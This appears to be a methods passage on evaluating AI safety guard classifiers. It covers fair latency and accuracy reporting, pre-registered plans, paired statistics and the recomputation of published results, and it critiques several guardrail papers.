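The abstract of *Reflex-Guard* combines the recall of its HistGradientBoosting version with the latency of its LightGBM version, claiming 95.9% recall at an end-to-end latency of 37.6 ms. The 37.6 ms is also only the sum of LightGBM's component times. HistGradientBoosting's mean end-to-end latency is 53 or 70 ms, depending on the table. The abstract compares the 37.6 ms with 255 ms for Llama Guard 2, which the paper took from earlier work instead of measuring on the same hardware.

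Settings other than precision must also match. The maximum input length matters because a classifier that reads only the first 512 tokens is faster but misses anything after them. In a cascade, the thresholds matter because they determine how many requests go to the slow stage. The time limit matters because the verdict fails for any request that exceeds it.

### What to put in the results table

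The table below shows a suitable format, filled in for the constructed server without the freeze. The hardware is also invented. The calculation assumes random arrivals in the last two rows, a 250 ms time limit, and a server that still finishes requests after they time out.

| Hardware | Batch size | Arrival rate | Input length | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Throughput | Timeout rate |
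|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A100 GPU | 1 | One at a time | 512 tokens | 20 ms | 20 ms | 20 ms | 50/s | 0% |
| One A100 GPU | 1 | 25/s | 512 tokens | 20 ms | 61 ms | 87 ms | 25/s | 0% |
| One A100 GPU | 1 | 40/s | 512 tokens | 46 ms | 152 ms | 227 ms | 39.8/s | 0.6% |

Throughput here counts only verdicts that arrive within the limit. The percentiles must include timed-out requests, counted as waits longer than 250 ms. Leaving them out would lower the 99th percentile in the last row from 227 to 205 ms. With a 200 ms limit, omitting them would keep the 99th percentile below 200 ms however overloaded the server was.

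## Putting the protocol together and checking a published result

### Three errors in one report

Suppose the developers of the constructed classifier test it on the attack-heavy set of 900 unsafe and 100 safe prompts, and it gives no verdict on a random 20% of each group. They try both thresholds on the test set and keep the loose one because it has the higher F1. Their code records every missing verdict as "unsafe", and they calculate latency by dividing the running time by the number of prompts. They report an F1 of 94.1%, a recall of 92% and a latency of 5 ms.

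A sound report would use a threshold fixed in advance, here the strict one. It would give 80% recall and a 5% FPR on the prompts the classifier answered, and state that 20% of verdicts failed. Of all unsafe prompts, the classifier caught 64% with an actual verdict. The mean wait was 315 ms, for full batches of 32 at 100 requests per second.

The table shows the effect of the two accuracy errors, separately and together.

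| Threshold | Failed verdicts | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Excluded | 80% | 5% | 88.6% |
| Loose | Excluded | 90% | 15% | 93.9% |
| Strict | Counted as unsafe | 84% | 24% | 90.0% |
| Loose | Counted as unsafe | 92% | 32% | 94.1% |

Together the two errors add 5.5 points to F1. If we change the threshold first, it accounts for 5.3 points and the failure rule for 0.2. If we change the failure rule first, it accounts for 1.4 points and the threshold for 4.1. Neither split is the right one. They differ because both errors turn missed prompts into caught ones, so the second change has fewer misses left to remove.

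The false positive rate rises from 5% to 32%, and the flawed report omits it. The report also omits a baseline that labels every input unsafe, whose F1 of 94.7% on this set is higher than the inflated score.

The strict threshold's result is sound because the developers fixed the threshold in advance, not because it scores lower. If they had fixed the loose threshold in advance, its recall of 90% and FPR of 15% would also have been an honest result. The strict threshold's FPR of 5% is still imprecise, because it comes from four false alarms among 80 answered safe prompts, with a 95% interval from 1.4% to 12.3%.

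Counting the time for the whole batch raises the reported latency from 5 to 160 ms, and including the time the batch takes to fill raises the mean to 315 ms. Correcting this latency error does not change F1 directly, but latency can affect accuracy when the system has a time limit. Requests in this set-up take between 160 and 470 ms, so with a limit of 400 ms, 7 of every 32 would time out. If the code counts timeouts as "unsafe", slowing the classifier down would raise its recall.

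### A plan fixed before testing

Evaluators can prevent these errors by writing down their choices in a dated plan before anyone sees a test score. The entries below are for a hypothetical comparison of two input guards, A and B.

| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Does A catch more unsafe prompts than B when each flags at most 1% of ordinary customer prompts? |
| Data | Exact file versions, 2,000 unsafe and 6,000 safe prompts, and a written definition of "unsafe" |
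| Splits | Half for validation and half for testing, with near-duplicates together and one whole source kept for testing only |
| Threshold | For each guard, the highest recall with at most 20 false alarms on the 3,000 safe validation prompts |
| Failed verdicts | One retry for timeouts, then "failed"; report failure rates by class, best and worst cases, and the as-deployed score |
| Reference labels | Two people who cannot see the verdicts check a random sample from every cell of each confusion matrix |
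| Timing | The same model builds and settings as in the accuracy test; single requests, then 10,000 requests at random intervals |
| Comparison | Differences in recall and FPR with 95% paired intervals, over five runs of each guard |
| Deviations | Any change after the first test score, listed with the results before and after it |

The cap of 20 false alarms is deliberately below 1% of 3,000, to leave only about a 4% chance that a guard's true FPR on similar prompts exceeds 1%.

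The plan should name one main comparison. Comparing every pair of ten classifiers takes 45 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level about two would look significant by chance even if all ten were equally good. Evaluators should also decide how large a difference would matter, because a one-point gain in recall may be statistically significant and still not justify replacing a classifier that already works.

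Some deviations from the plan are reasonable. For example, evaluators should fix a parser that misreads valid answers. But people look for bugs mainly when a result disappoints them, so evaluators should apply the fix to every classifier and publish the results with and without it. Dropping a dataset, adding retries for one model or rewording the safety question after a poor score are also deviations. A plan can reduce the number of deviations by including conditional rules, such as "if more than 5% of verdicts fail, report the best and worst cases as the main result".

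### Differences between classifiers and between runs

Two classifiers tested on the same prompts tend to misclassify the same ones. Separate confidence intervals don't account for this and can hide a real difference. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate at 85.3% (95% interval 83.4% to 87.1%), followed by WildGuard at 82.8% (80.8% to 84.8%). These intervals overlap, and if the scores are treated as independent, the 2.5-point difference has a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 5.2 points.

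Young also used McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts that one model got right and the other got wrong. If b is the number that only Qwen3Guard got right and c is the number that only the other model got right, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). Here b − c is about 36, and the reported p-value below 0.001 means b + c was less than about 120. The paired interval for the difference is then 1.0 to 4.0 points or narrower, so Qwen3Guard really was more accurate on this kind of test set.

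F1 needs a different method, such as the paired bootstrap that Bengio and colleagues use to compare classifiers. Evaluators repeatedly resample the items, keeping both classifiers' verdicts on each item paired, and calculate the difference in F1 each time. The middle 95% of those differences is the interval. If the set contains near-duplicates, evaluators resample whole groups of near-duplicates instead of single items. Young resampled each model's predictions separately, which gives an interval for each model's score but not for the difference between scores.

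Resampling items doesn't capture the variation between runs. Many generative classifiers produce their output partly at random, so they can give different verdicts on the same prompt. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) presents guard models that check conversations against a policy written by the operator. It reports the standard deviation of F1 across two to six runs of each model on each benchmark. On the WildGuard benchmark, this was 0.07 points for the paper's own 8-billion-parameter model, 5.85 for ShieldGemma and 7.71 for NVIDIA's NemoGuard. A single run of NemoGuard could easily score 8 points too high or too low.

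On another benchmark, XSTest, the three best models had mean F1 scores of 93.6%, 93.5% and 93.2% over six runs, with standard deviations of 1.33, 0.77 and 1.85 points. The order of the three could therefore change if the test were run again.

Hoover and colleagues also failed to reproduce a published score. NemoGuard's reported F1 on the WildGuard benchmark was 77.5%, but they measured 64.5%. Some of its outputs included a rating of the user's message but not of the response, which was the one they needed. Their own prompt may have contributed, because its instructions call for both ratings, but its output format has a field only for the response.

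The 13-point gap is inconclusive because it is based on only three runs. With a standard deviation of 7.71 points, the 95% interval for NemoGuard's average ranges from about 45% to 84%, which includes the published score. The missing ratings may also be causing the variation, if their number changes from run to run. With averaging alone, it would take over 200 runs to estimate this F1 to within one point. A format that the model follows reliably would help more.

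To include variation between runs and between items, evaluators can resample both in each round of the bootstrap. They should keep the prompt template fixed, because its effect can be larger than either. When Young tried seven templates, accuracy varied by 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard-8B and by 20.7 points for the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma.

### What a reader can recompute

A reader can check much of a paper with arithmetic. If it gives recall, FPR and F1 but not the share of unsafe items, the three imply it:

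p = F1 × FPR / (2 × recall − F1 × (1 + recall − FPR)).

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor retrains when new threats get past it. On requests for help with gambling, the first version had a recall of 42.58%, an FPR of 17.79% and an F1 of 52.42%. The formula gives a prevalence of 47%, so labelling every request unsafe would have an F1 of about 64%. Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 of 63.2% on the same set is therefore no better than that.

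Counts allow more checks than percentages. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a paper on a guardrail for local hardware, reports both. Its system flagged 1 of 238 safe prompts, or 0.42%, with a 95% interval of 0.07% to 2.34%. Because the interval extends above 1%, the data do not establish an FPR below 1%. The system classified 600 of 607 prompts correctly, while a conventional machine-learning classifier got 579 right. The published p-value from McNemar's test, 0.000119, matches 24 prompts that only the new system got right and 3 that only the conventional classifier did.

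Recomputing can also expose small inconsistencies. Hoover and colleagues used DynaGuard to check whether another model's 541 responses followed instructions, then had that model rewrite the ones DynaGuard flagged. Their confusion matrix reproduces all five published metrics. By their count, 309 responses were correct at first and rewriting fixed 32 more, which gives at most 341, or 63.0%, but the paper reports 63.8%. The difference of four responses hardly matters and may come from a separate run, but readers needed the counts to find it.

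| What a paper publishes | What a reader can recompute |
|---|---|
| Recall, FPR and F1 | Prevalence, precision and the always-unsafe baseline |
| Counts for each class | Confidence intervals and results at another prevalence |
| Each item's verdicts and reference label | Paired intervals, results by source and other failure rules |
| Each item's score | Results at other thresholds, and AUROC |
| Raw outputs | Parser errors and hidden failures |
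| Each request's time | Percentiles and the timeout rate under another limit |

Another quick check is to compare a baseline's scores across papers. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a competing guard model, reports an F1 of 0.86 for Qwen3Guard-8B on prompts from the Aegis 2.0 benchmark, and Ming and colleagues report 85.8% on Aegis 2.0. The agreement suggests that neither team ran the model badly. A large disagreement, as with NemoGuard, is a reason to check the prompts and parsers before trusting either score.

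Readers cannot repair some omissions in a published result. If a paper gives neither an FPR nor the counts to calculate it, its accuracy claims mean little, because a rule that labels everything unsafe has a recall of 100%. If a paper parses written verdicts but doesn't report how often parsing fails, readers cannot tell how much the failures affect recall. If the classifier being tested also supplied the reference labels, its score measures only agreement with itself. A latency figure cannot support a claim about waiting time unless the paper gives the batch size and defines when timing starts and stops, though the accuracy results may still be sound. A missing confidence interval is much less serious if the paper gives counts, because readers can calculate the interval from them.

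Readers should also check which data each choice was based on. Ming and colleagues gave a version extra training if its F1 on the latest threat was below 95%. For one threat, a score of 92.65% triggered this training, which raised it to 96.65%. The paper reports the 92.65% as a test result, so the test data seem to have helped decide when training stopped, which makes the final score somewhat too high. The size of the bias is unknown, but a four-point improvement in F1 is unlikely to be all luck.

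### Checking the 57-point gap

A classifier can pass every check described so far and still do badly on new kinds of prompts. Young reports that Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study, a gap of 57.2 points. Young suggests in the abstract that one cause may be training data contamination, meaning that the model had trained on the public test prompts.

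The 57.2-point gap is the difference in accuracy between the public and the new prompts. The often-quoted 85.3% is the accuracy on all 1,445 prompts, and the drop from that figure to the accuracy on the new prompts would be 51.5 points. Young mentions 85.3% and the 57.2-point gap together in the discussion section, so readers could easily mistake 85.3% for the baseline.

Accuracy also combines results on safe and harmful prompts, and about 62% of the public prompts are labelled harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. The published rates imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% to 91% of the harmful public prompts and 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones. Recall therefore fell by between 53 and 62 points. The different mix of prompts does not explain that drop, and neither does chance, since the margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points.

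The labels may explain part of it. The new prompts wrap requests in plausible professional or personal stories, and the counts show that borderline questions were labelled harmful too. One of these is about which household chemicals people should never mix. The set also includes a request for a refund after a grandmother's death and a question about how an organisation would detect a disinformation campaign. A guard that lets these through may be applying a different definition of harm, one that many operators would prefer. The annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this shows only that they applied the study's definition consistently.

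The ranking by gap would also favour a rule that flags every prompt. Young recommends generalisation as the main measure for guard models and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best, because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. A rule that flags everything would rank higher, because its accuracy would rise from 62% to 93%, as all but ten of the new prompts are labelled harmful. With so few safe prompts, the test cannot show whether a guard recognises harm in a professional framing or simply flags the framing.

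Granite's score also depends on how missing verdicts are counted. In Young's main results, it flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts, but in the error analysis it let through only 12.5%. The parser most likely found no verdict for the other 37.6%, which fits the report that this model sometimes answered prompts instead of classifying them. Counting those cases as "unsafe" would raise its recall to 87.5%, above Qwen3Guard's 82.0%, and its FPR to 34%.

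Later work supports part of Young's finding. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because the second figure pools scores from separately trained probes whose scales may differ. But accuracy also fell by 1 to 25 points on each of the six datasets with an official test split.

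Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. A large drop can therefore occur because the new prompts come from different sources, even if the model has never seen any test prompt. However, Fomin did not test Qwen3Guard and found smaller drops than the one Young reports.

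Ming and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-8B on new material. Its F1 was between 68% and 96% on six public benchmarks. On six sets of prompts that disguise familiar harms in new ways, it scored between 61% and 97%, with only the lowest score below the public range. On three new categories of harm, such as misinformation about territorial sovereignty, it scored 21%, 55% and 63%. These results confirm that the model can fail badly on new prompts, especially where the definition of harm is new, but they don't show that it loses anything like 57 points in general. Sangfor also chose these threats because they had got past its own product, so the results are weak evidence of how often such failures occur.

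Neither study shows that Qwen3Guard memorised public prompts, and Young says that contamination is unproven. Neves and colleagues report that the detector protectai-v2 had an F1 of 100% on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0% on JBB-Behaviors, and they take this as evidence of memorisation. That claim calls for similar caution because protectai-v2 is designed to detect prompt injections. The examples Young prints from JailbreakBench, the source of JBB-Behaviors, are plain harmful requests, so an injection detector could work correctly without flagging any of them.

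To separate these explanations, evaluators need new prompts in matched pairs, one harmful and one harmless, with the same framing and topic. If a guard flags both, it is reacting to the framing. If it passes both, reviewers can check whether it missed a real harm or whether the operator defines harm differently from the guard's training data. Young acknowledges that the study's new prompts may favour attack styles its author expected to work, so people who have not seen the guard's errors should write the pairs. Evaluators should eventually publish the prompts so that others can check the labels. Once the prompts are public, developers can train on them, so each later test of generalisation needs a new set.
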